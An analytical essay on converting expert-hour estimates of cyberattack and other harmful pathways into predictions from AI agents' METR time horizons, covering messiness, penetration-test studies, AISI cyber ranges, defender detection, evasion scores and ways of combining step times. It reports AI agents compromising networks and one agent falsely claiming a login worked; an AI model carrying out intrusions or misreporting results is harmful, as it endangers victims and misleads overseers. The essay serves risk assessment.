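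METR found a similar pattern when it checked SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had estimated how long its issues would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Four issues marked as under 15 minutes took METR's contractors between 8 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33, but two issues marked as one to four hours took them two to three hours.

A job that takes an insider 40 hours would take a newcomer about 41 if missing context adds a fixed amount of time, but between 226 and 744 if the ratios in the table apply. A handful of short issues is too little evidence to decide between the two, though a fixed addition is less plausible for long projects, which usually depend on more unwritten knowledge.

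The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes. None of the three models managed it in about 30 runs, although the strongest, OpenAI's o1, had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. But contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, whereas the models knew the tools and struggled with the larger codebase.

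### What the attacker already knows

Before reconnaissance, an experienced attacker resembles the contractor, skilled in the field but new to this network. After weeks inside, the same person may know parts of the network as well as its administrators do and so resemble the maintainer, as a disgruntled employee does from the start.

METR measures horizons by how long tasks take newcomers, so an estimate from someone who knows the target must be converted before it is compared with a horizon. Suppose a veteran intruder estimates that a step takes 4 hours in a familiar network. Without conversion, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 1 would have a 75% chance of success. Adding 80 minutes for orientation lowers this to 69%. Multiplying the 4 hours by the smallest and largest ratios in the table instead lowers it to 35% and 14%, respectively.

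The veteran's time may still be the right estimate if the AI system did the reconnaissance itself and kept good notes. An analyst who lists reconnaissance as a separate step should not use newcomers' times for the later steps, because that would count the orientation time twice.

Part of an insider's advantage is already having a working setup and knowing the context. When METR (2025) tested agents on real issues from software projects, it set up a working environment for each issue so that agents could start immediately, as a maintainer would. METR still worried that some issue descriptions were too brief to work from. An attacker has to set up the environment and find the missing context.

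### METR's messiness score

METR uses "messiness" to mean features of real work that test tasks mostly lack. Kwa and colleagues defined 16 such features, and two contractors and a researcher marked each as present or absent in METR's longer tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of features present.

Some factors concern the setting, such as a real problem that nobody has simplified, an unusual situation, or an environment that can change while the agent does nothing. Others concern mistakes and limits, such as a resource that runs out, a state that is hard to reset, or an error that permanently lowers the achievable score. An opponent may also exploit weak play, or several processes may need coordinating at once.

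Several more factors concern feedback. The agent may have no way to check its answer, may not know all the scoring criteria, or may be unable to tell whether its action caused an effect. The scoring may involve human judgement, or require a result that is useful as well as formally correct. The remaining factors are whether the agent must seek out information, modify itself or its tools, or improve itself in general.

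METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A break-in at a defended company would plausibly score at least 8. It is a real-world problem in a changing environment with active opponents, the intruder has to search for information, and mistakes can be irreversible. The intruder also can't reset the network, often can't verify a result, and may not know whether a connection was lost because defenders discovered the break-in or because of an ordinary fault.

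Kwa and colleagues separated the effect of messiness from that of length by comparing each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness scores explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

Progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Transformer argues that METR's headline result should have been the messier half, where no model exceeded 30%. But some of that poor performance is due to length, since messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the models are now old.

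The 8-point figure can't be extended to real operations. Raising the score from 3 to 12 would subtract about 73 percentage points, which would make a predicted success rate of 60% negative. Kwa and colleagues also chose the factors partly because they expected the models of the time to struggle with them, and they warn that corrections based on the score may work less well for much later models.

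### Why messiness does not convert into extra hours

An analyst might express the messiness penalty as additional human time. For the model with a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 1, one point of messiness lowers the chance of completing a 4-hour task from 75% to 67%. The model has the same 67% chance of completing a tidy 5.9-hour task, so the messiness seems to add almost two hours.

No one would necessarily spend those two extra hours working. If one wrong command would end the attempt, a careful expert might still need only 4 hours, while a careless AI system would fail far more often. The conversion from messiness to hours also depends on the model, so the result doesn't describe the task itself. With a steepness of 0.66, the same point of messiness on the same task would seem to add 2.8 hours.

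In one of METR's experiments, disorder made a task take people longer but raised an AI model's success rate, contrary to what its time horizon would predict. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. Kwa and colleagues replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24. Given o1's 39-minute horizon and a steepness of 1, its success rate should have fallen from 62% to 42%, but it rose from 34% to 50%.

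This happened because the original question called the document the "AR report", but the file was named "ARA report". The model often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. There were only about 100 runs across the different versions, so the rise may be partly chance.

Human times already include some effects of disorder, such as the 29 extra minutes spent searching through badly named files, so adding hours for disorder could count those effects twice. It is safer to leave the expert-hours unchanged and adjust the probability of success, using results from tasks with the same kind of disorder.

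### Ten professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports a test under real-world conditions far messier than those of a contest. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers ran their own agent system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first 10 hours, to match the professionals' limit on active work.

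The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals, on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. Nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were valid. The professionals averaged about seven valid findings, and each found at least one critical weakness. The study doesn't yield a horizon because it counted findings in a fixed time instead of measuring how long people took to reach a fixed goal.

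Contest results can be a poor guide to performance on a live network. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's challenges when it ran inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside a simpler agent, so its time horizon on those puzzles would have been similar either way. On the live network, GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS but finished below all ten in the simpler agent. The researchers think ARTEMIS helps with planning and carrying out work in a complex environment, which a single-machine puzzle hardly tests. However, they ran each set-up on the network only once.

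Disorder in real systems hindered both the agents and the human professionals. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords had worked when the server had only sent it back to the login page, an error that anyone looking at the screen would notice. It also missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found through a graphical interface. But both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that every professional missed, because modern browsers would not open the server's page and ARTEMIS worked from the command line.

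Context also affected performance. ARTEMIS could find four weaknesses it had missed once the researchers gave it hints, which suggests that its main problem was recognising what to look for. The top-scoring professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before the timed work began, and the researchers say that this sped up the later work. One such case is not enough to separate the effect of preparation from that of skill.

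The test ran on the university's live network, but the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

### Adding defenders

When defenders are actively looking for intruders, an expert-hour estimate has to specify how much risk of detection the attacker accepts. An expert who could finish in 20 hours might spend 40 working more quietly. Detection also affects how much an AI system gains from working faster. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching an intruder in each hour of activity, an expert who needs 20 hours has a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed, while an AI system that does the same work in 4 hours has an 81% chance. But if detection depends on the number of suspicious actions, working faster doesn't help, and a system that tries everything is more likely to be caught than a patient person.

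AISI's earlier simulated networks, including the one with the 20-hour estimate, leave all this out. Models are not penalized for setting off alerts in them, so AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has stronger security controls, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

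Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. Even with only 12 runs, a perfect record implies a true success rate of at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

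A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Most importantly, no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. The news reports give the models' running times but no human completion time, so the result can't be stated in expert-hours.

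A 15-hour attack is short compared with the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's cases, which suggests that a model might finish before many organisations noticed. But many of the intruders in those cases were trying to stay hidden, and a model that doesn't try to hide might be caught much sooner.

The security company Irregular tested evasion separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models were almost level on evasion, at 52% and 51%. Only one of them solved Zero Energy, and it did so in every completed run. Better evasion probably doesn't explain that difference. A horizon that grows because models get better at long attacks may therefore indicate little about how often defenders would catch them.

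Few experiments so far include defenders who respond. Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that attackers' success fell from 100% to 0% when an AI system defended the network. This is a press release from a company that sells such systems. It says that the defence prevented attacks completely in "multiple configurations", so it is unclear how often it failed in others.

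### Whether horizons overstate the danger

Time horizons may make AI systems look more dangerous than they are, because METR's tasks are tidier than real operations and models do worse on untidy ones. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of letting a program score it. Writing for METR, a main contributor to the 2025 paper adds that developers train models extensively on tasks a program can grade, so it is hard to build such tasks without overstating real-world performance.

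This last argument is weaker for intrusions than for software development. Code can pass every test and still be unusable, whereas an attacker can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it. An agent can misread even feedback this clear, as ARTEMIS's false reports show, but the attacker can easily check again.

The strongest reply is that many real targets are poorly defended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who says the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but also that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy lacks the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations have. These systems make a network messier, but they can also make it easier to break into.

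Well-run organisations have hidden weaknesses too. When AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to examine a test version of their own research platform, they found a previously unknown error that would have let attackers impersonate other users. The staff knew the platform well, so the exercise doesn't show that an outsider would have found the error.

AI systems have already broken into real, disorderly networks. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes the breach that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. An autonomous agent system carried out the whole intrusion in thousands of separate actions. Such cases show that disorder doesn't always stop an AI system, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody has a full count of the failures.

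An attacker who can choose among targets doesn't need a high success rate against all of them. Suppose one organisation in five is weakly defended, and a model succeeds 60% of the time against those and 5% of the time against the rest. Ten attempts on organisations chosen at random would have an 83% chance of at least one success. An attacker who could recognise the weakly defended organisations would have an 84% chance with two attempts.

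Against one well-defended organisation, ten attempts with a 5% chance of success each would have only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the defenders learned nothing from the earlier attempts. Ignoring messiness and defence therefore overstates the danger to a particular well-guarded target much more than the danger that some organisation somewhere will be breached. OpenAI makes this distinction in its definition of a Critical cyber capability, which refers to attacks on "hardened" targets and gives no number of hours.

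## Adding step times into a time for the whole pathway

Adding up the median expert times for the steps of a harmful pathway can underestimate the time for the whole pathway. Suppose a pathway has five steps, each with a median of 4 hours, meaning that half of skilled people finish the step within 4 hours. The medians add up to 20 hours. But if the step times vary as much as such times usually do, the median person needs about 28 hours for all five steps, and the average is about 33.

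### Medians do not add up

The gap arises because a step can overrun by far more than it can finish early. A 4-hour step can finish at most 4 hours early, but it can run 10 or 20 hours over.

Suppose the step times are lognormal with σ = 1, so their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of people then take between 1.5 and 11 hours for a step. This spread is realistic, since METR's figures imply a σ of 0.78 for single timed attempts and about 1.1 for its staff's estimates.

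The mean of a lognormal time is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which gives 6.6 hours per step. Means can always be added, so the average total is 33 hours. The median of the total has no simple formula, but it is roughly 28 hours if the steps are independent. Only about a quarter of people would finish within 20 hours.

METR's task times are geometric means, which equal the median when times are lognormal. Adding METR-style times for the five steps therefore gives 20 hours, while timing people on the whole pathway would give about 28. Using the 20-hour total makes the pathway look slightly easier than it is. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 1, the predicted chance of success is 37.5% at 20 hours and 30% at 28.

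But step times are rarely independent. Someone who is quick at one programming step will probably be quick at the next, and an expert who underestimates one step may underestimate them all. The table shows how correlation between the logarithms of the step times changes the total.

| Correlation between steps | Median total | Mean total | One person in ten needs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 hours | 33 hours | 56 hours |
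| 0.5 | 24 hours | 33 hours | 66 hours |
| Perfect | 20 hours | 33 hours | 72 hours |

If step times are perfectly correlated, the sum of their medians equals the median total, but very long totals are also more common than if step times were independent. All these figures are labour time, not elapsed time, which depends on the critical path.

### Retries and alternative routes

The totals so far assume that every step works the first time. If steps can fail, the total also depends on how much the attacker must redo after each failure. Suppose there are five steps, and each attempt at a step takes exactly 4 hours and works three times out of four. If the attacker only has to repeat the failed step, the average total is 27 hours. If the attacker has to start over after every failure, perhaps because the victim notices and blocks their access, the average is 51 hours.

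Alternative routes can shorten the total. Suppose one step can be done in two unrelated ways, each with a median of 4 hours and the same spread as before. Someone who can tell in advance which will be quicker needs a median of 2.3 hours. Two people who start at the same time, one on each route, also finish the step after a median of 2.3 hours, but together they spend 4.6 hours of labour. Someone who has to choose without knowing which is quicker still needs a median of 4 hours.

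### A chain of steps is not one long task

Estimating an AI system's chance of completing the pathway raises a different problem. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and a steepness k of 0.7. This k is close to the 0.66 calculated earlier from OpenAI's data and somewhat lower than the average for METR's original tasks, which is about 0.87 when converted from METR's units.

By the logistic formula, this model completes a single 20-hour task half the time and a 4-hour task 75.5% of the time. If the pathway is five independent 4-hour steps and all must succeed, the model's chance of completing it is 0.755⁵, or about 25%. With a k of 0.87, that chance would be 33%. The five steps would be easier than the single task only if k were above about 1.2.

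The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the same 20 hours of work:

| Division of the work | Logistic, k = 0.7 | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two 10-hour steps | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| Five 4-hour steps | 25% | 50% | 27% |
| Twenty 1-hour steps | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The constant-hazard column comes from a model that Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed as an explanation of METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The horizon h is then the agent's half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

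p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model has an 87% chance at each of the five 4-hour steps, so its chance of completing all five is 0.87⁵, or about 50%, the same as for the single 20-hour task. If this rule is right, the analyst can add up the hours and ignore how the work is divided into steps.

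### Which curve fits

Ord compared his curve with METR's results for six agents. Overall it fitted about as well as the logistic, better for some agents and worse for others, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He judged the fit by eye and called for a formal test.

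Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after that test went against it. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has an extra number, the shape, that lets the hazard change. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and anything lower means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates were significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. As the table shows, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives almost the same results as the logistic for chains of steps.

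It isn't clear from the data which of those two curves is better. The logistic fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. The curves give very different estimates for very short tasks, and the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. This matters for pathways with many short steps, where a small difference in the success rate per step has a large effect on the chance of completing the whole pathway.

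*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, criticises METR for treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Its full title includes the claim that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

Differences in difficulty could also explain why the hazard seems to fall. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are easier per hour than others, the average curve flattens even when every task has a constant hazard. Suppose a model has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and 5 hours on the rest. On average, it completes 77% of 4-hour tasks and 47% of 20-hour tasks. If each step of a pathway is equally likely to be of either kind, independently of the other steps, the model's chance of completing five 4-hour steps is 77% to the fifth power, or about 28%. If all five steps are of the same kind, with either kind equally likely, its chance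 is 47%.

Whether to multiply or add therefore depends on how similar the steps are. Multiplying fits better when a pathway combines deceiving people, writing code and handling equipment, while adding fits better when it is a single long piece of programming.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, which gives a rough check on the formula. With the model's 12-hour horizon and a k of 0.7, the formula predicts 41% success if the 20 hours of work count as one task, and 2% if they count as 32 independent steps of equal length. The 2% prediction fits the failures better, but under the same assumptions the model should have completed about 8 steps on average, and it completed 16. A few unusually hard steps late in the attack would explain both the ten failures and the 16 completed steps.

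### Recovery, and steps that nobody can skip

Multiplying the success rates also assumes that one failed step ends the attempt. If the model in the five-step example could detect each failure and retry once, with the same independent chance of success, each step would succeed 94% of the time and the whole chain would succeed 73% of the time instead of 25%.

Repetition helps much less if the model fails some steps every time. Suppose it always fails 15% of steps, and the 75.5% average includes those failures. The chance that none of the five steps is one of these is 0.85⁵, or 44%, and retries cannot raise the success rate above that. METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always failed about a third of tasks close to its horizon, which suggests that such steps are common.

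Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier failures. METR's baseliners had a horizon of 1.5 hours, so with a constant hazard they should have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern. The later analysis estimated a Weibull shape of 0.37 for people.

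The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* concludes from the falling hazard that dividing a long plan among several AI agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. This is true if the hazard falls because an agent learns as it works. But the hazard may instead fall because the tasks still going after several hours are mostly the easy ones, as in the example with two half-lives. In that case, a new agent that takes over one of the easy tasks starts at that task's low failure rate.

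If the model cannot do one step, its chance of completing the whole pathway is zero, even if the other four steps are trivial. Its time for the pathway is then infinite, while the human total is still 28 hours and doesn't reflect the impossible step. An attacker could have a person do that step. The model would then have a 33% chance of completing the other four, and the attacker would be limited by the person's 4 hours of work rather than the 28 hours for the whole pathway. If a later model learned to do the missing step as reliably as the others, the chance of completing the pathway without help would rise from zero to 25%, even with no other improvement.

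### Times on an attack graph

Security researchers had to combine step times long before anyone measured AI horizons. In April 2005, a team at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory had to estimate how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to a small industrial control system. In *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) drew the possible attacks as a graph. Each point is a stage of the attack, such as having control of a particular machine, and each line between two points shows the expected time to get from one to the other. The method adds the times along each route and treats the quickest route as the main danger.

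Their method for estimating the time to break into one machine appears in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005). It distinguishes three situations:

- The attacker already has a working exploit for one of the machine's known flaws. This takes one working day on average, a figure that McQueen and colleagues chose "somewhat arbitrarily" from two conflicting sources.
- The machine has known flaws, but the attacker has to find or write an exploit. This takes 5.8 days for each flaw the attacker tries.
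- No known flaw is usable, so the attacker has to wait for a new one or discover it. For an expert this takes 21 days on average, and for a novice 193, because a novice can use only about 15% of new flaws.

The estimate for a machine is the average of the three times, weighted by how likely each situation is for an attacker of a given skill. For an expert attacking the most exposed machine in the control system, the estimate was 2.9 days. Adding 1 day for reconnaissance beforehand and 2 days to gain control of the physical equipment afterwards gave a total of 5.9 days for the route.

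The improvements reduced the number of serious flaws found by a scanner from 154 to 21. But the most exposed machine still had 11 of its 19 known flaws, and the expert's time for it rose only to 3.8 days. The whole route therefore took 6.8 days, less than a day longer than before. Someone counting only flaws would have expected a far greater improvement, which is a good reason to look at whole routes.

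The times in the graph can be added because they are expected times, which are means. Using the shortest route's mean as the attacker's time is less justified. In the earlier example, two routes each have a median of 4 hours and a mean of 6.6 hours, but someone who always knows which will be quicker needs 3.2 hours on average. A graph with many similar routes therefore overestimates the time a well-informed attacker needs. It can also overestimate the time for later machines, because McQueen and colleagues ignored the possibility that two machines share a flaw.

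The model's days mix calendar time with working time, so they are not a measure of expert-hours. The 5.8 days is the average delay between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code, while the single day for a ready exploit means eight hours of work. McQueen and colleagues had not validated the times and used them mainly to compare the same system before and after the changes. An error that affects both versions partly cancels out in that comparison, but none of it would cancel out if someone compared the 5.9 days with an AI system's horizon.

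Several later papers also measured security in time. Leversage and Byres (2007), in *Comparing Electronic Battlefields*, divided the target system into zones and described the attacker's progress with models that biologists had used for predators. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* represents attack strategies as Markov chains, in which the attacker moves between states with fixed probabilities, and gives the result as an interval instead of a single number. A Markov chain can include returns to an earlier state, so it can represent the failures that raised the average from 27 to 51 hours. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the 2005 formula.

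### Attack steps as probabilities

A more recent approach estimates each step's chance of success instead of the time it takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", or objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between machines.

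They chose probabilities because they wanted to estimate harm, measured as expected economic damage per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They can't get the chance of success from a duration alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adds that breaking this chance down by step shows which defences would help most and which abilities need new tests. Speed affects the number of attempts, since an attacker who works faster can attack more often.

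Every tactic in a model must succeed for the attack to succeed. Experts estimate each tactic's chance of success assuming the previous one worked, and these estimates are multiplied to get the chance for the whole attack. An attacker who has passed one difficult step is probably skilled, and experts can allow for that when estimating the next. This solves part of the problem with simple multiplication in the five-step example.

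The models also include different ways of combining methods within a tactic. If two independent methods work 40% and 30% of the time, an attacker who needs both to work succeeds 12% of the time, and one who can try both but needs only one to work succeeds 58% of the time. An attacker who can try only one method succeeds 30% to 40% of the time, depending on the choice.

Murray and colleagues considered detailed attack trees, which map every route through a particular network. They rejected them because no single network represents all possible victims, data on particular set-ups are scarce, and experts would have to supply an unmanageable number of estimates. A drawback of the simpler models is that if an attacker uses a tactic several times, the expert has to give one estimate for all the uses together.

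To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a step with an AI system that could solve all the tasks in a benchmark up to a certain difficulty. One of the two benchmarks was Cybench, and they used its first-solve times only to rank the tasks. The ranking would stay the same if every recorded time were ten times too long, so this method avoids much of the trouble that contest times cause for horizons.

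Nine of the 43 experts approached took part in two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They covered only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to imitate five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's.

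The models suggest that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges those experts gave. Narrowing a range can lower the mean without changing the central estimate. In the five-step pathway, for example, reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 would cut the average from 33 hours to 23. Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions.

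Multiplying step probabilities has weaknesses that adding step times lacks. If an expert underestimates each of ten step times by 10%, the total is also 10% too low, but the same error in each of ten probabilities makes the product 65% too low. Splitting the pathway into more steps makes each probability easier to estimate but adds more factors to multiply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also warns that experts may imagine different attacks for different steps, so that the product describes no attack that could really happen.

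The probabilities are also no better supported than the hours, because published success rates for individual steps are rare. In the one check that the companion paper reports, the researchers secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before an expert reviewed them, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert could recognise implausible numbers, but not that the original ones were right.

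The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models. The simulated experts thought that fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would keep attackers from using all of the time AI saved them. If they are right, halving the expert-hours an attack requires would less than double the number of attacks.

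## Whether an expert-hour means the same in different domains

Comparing a harmful pathway with a time horizon usually means assuming, without saying so, that ten hours of software work, ten hours of intrusion and ten hours of biology are equally hard for an AI system because they take skilled people equally long. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the few models that allow a check of this assumption. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours on mostly software tasks, and Lyptus Research estimated about three hours on hacking tasks. With a steepness of 1, those horizons imply a 55% and a 23% chance, respectively, of completing a ten-hour task. Token limits and different ways of timing people probably explain some of the gap, but nobody has worked out how much.

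### METR's comparison of 2025

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, ranging from contest mathematics to driving. It mostly reused published AI scores and combined them with whatever information it could find on how long the tasks take people. Few of the human times came from proper baselines.

| Benchmark | Work | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research tasks | Timed attempts for most tasks, estimates for the rest |
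| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' times for each question |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One METR researcher's own attempts at 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | A harder mathematics exam | Estimates based on the exam's three-hour limit |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | The same researcher's typical times on similar puzzles |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | Length of recorded demonstrations |
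| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Driving | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |

Mathematics, science questions and programming formed a cluster, with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's software improved much more slowly; its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

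These values are out of date, since METR's time horizon for software has risen from about 100 minutes to at least 12 hours. But METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Even within this comparison, METR defined an hour in more than one way. For the mathematics benchmarks and OSWorld, it adjusted the times to account for people who fail, which gives the labour spent per success. For its own suite, it counted only the time of people who succeeded. Under METR's assumptions, the hardest AIME question takes about 24 minutes, and a student who would get roughly 10 of the 15 questions right has a 10% chance of solving it. The adjustment therefore raises its time to about four hours, an hour longer than the whole exam. METR acknowledges that this difference in method may make its software horizons look too short beside the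 others.

### Where length predicts little

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. METR therefore considered the link between length and difficulty too weak for a meaningful time horizon if doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models.

Video questions fell below that minimum. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, though the benchmark's longest videos run for about an hour. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. Extra time makes a task harder when it adds chances to fail, and extra footage may not add any.

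METR assumed that hard programming puzzles take people five times as long as easy ones, 40 minutes versus 8. But AI success fell so much from easy to hard puzzles that, judging by the trend on METR's own software tasks, the hard ones would have to take about 40 times as long. METR thinks it more likely that hard puzzles are difficult for reasons that have little to do with length. An hour of puzzle-solving may therefore differ in difficulty for AI from an hour of routine programming, even though both are coding.

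### Newer measurements

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models written tasks from 22 families of jobs, including management, law and farming. People with experience in each job estimated how long each task would take a person and graded the answers. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits.

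Success fell significantly with task length in only 11 of the 22 families. Doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by about 8% across all the data, and by about 12% in the family with the strongest effect. The same analysis of METR's software data gives 38%. None of these families meets METR's own minimum for a time horizon to mean much.

The problem shows in the overall curve, where raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% cuts the "horizon" from about 100 hours to less than three seconds.

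Success rates also differed between domains for tasks of similar length. In construction, where the average task took 12.1 hours, 68.4% of answers were acceptable, compared with 49.8% in law, where the average was 10.1 hours. Stricter grading in law may explain some of the gap. Computing and the sciences, which matter more for harmful pathways, had much closer success rates, at 55.6% and 54.8%, and their curves had similar slopes. This gives some support for treating an hour of scientific desk work like an hour of computing, but not for treating laboratory work the same way, because the survey covered only what a model can do in text.

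The durations are the survey's weakest part, since workers reported them from experience and nobody timed the work. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the reports would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain why their curve is so much flatter than METR's, and they consider errors that large implausible. They think the nature of the work is a more likely reason, because many of their tasks are open-ended while METR's have definite answers. The format may also matter, since each prompt contained all the necessary information and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Such an answer probably doesn't do everything that a worker had in mind when reporting a week-long task.

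*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer test of computer use, found a stronger link between human time and difficulty for AI agents, but with many exceptions. Of the tasks that would take a skilled user more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. Many of these quick tasks depend on seeing the screen correctly and interacting with it, which people do with little effort.

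Comparisons of long tasks are harder to find. *BixBench3* describes a software benchmark, SWE-Marathon, with 20 projects that would take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours, whereas most biology benchmarks consist of short questions or isolated analyses. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, notes that only a few benchmarks report human times and argues that this prevents wider use of METR's method.

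### What an hour leaves out

In computer work, as in the laboratory, the time an expert spends on a task doesn't include their years of training. Someone may recognise a software flaw in ten minutes after ten years of studying similar ones. The same ten-minute step may be easy for a language model if people have written about such flaws at length and the model has absorbed much of that experience, but it may be impossible if the knowledge is unwritten and known to only a few specialists.

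METR reports that even within its own suite, the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. If the less experienced people were slower, the cybersecurity tasks look longer than they would with people as experienced as the software group, and a model that completes them looks more capable.

The same number of hours can also involve very different kinds of work. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours to read ten million words in search of one fact. METR doesn't count that as a long task, since the reading can be split up. An intruder who sorts through stolen documents is doing similar work, so the hours a human would need for that step could greatly exaggerate its difficulty for an AI system.

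A mouse click, by contrast, takes a person about a second, but AI agents often get it wrong. The original OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of them. The agents had often planned the right action but missed the button. Adding up the human time for each step in a pathway would give clicks almost no weight.

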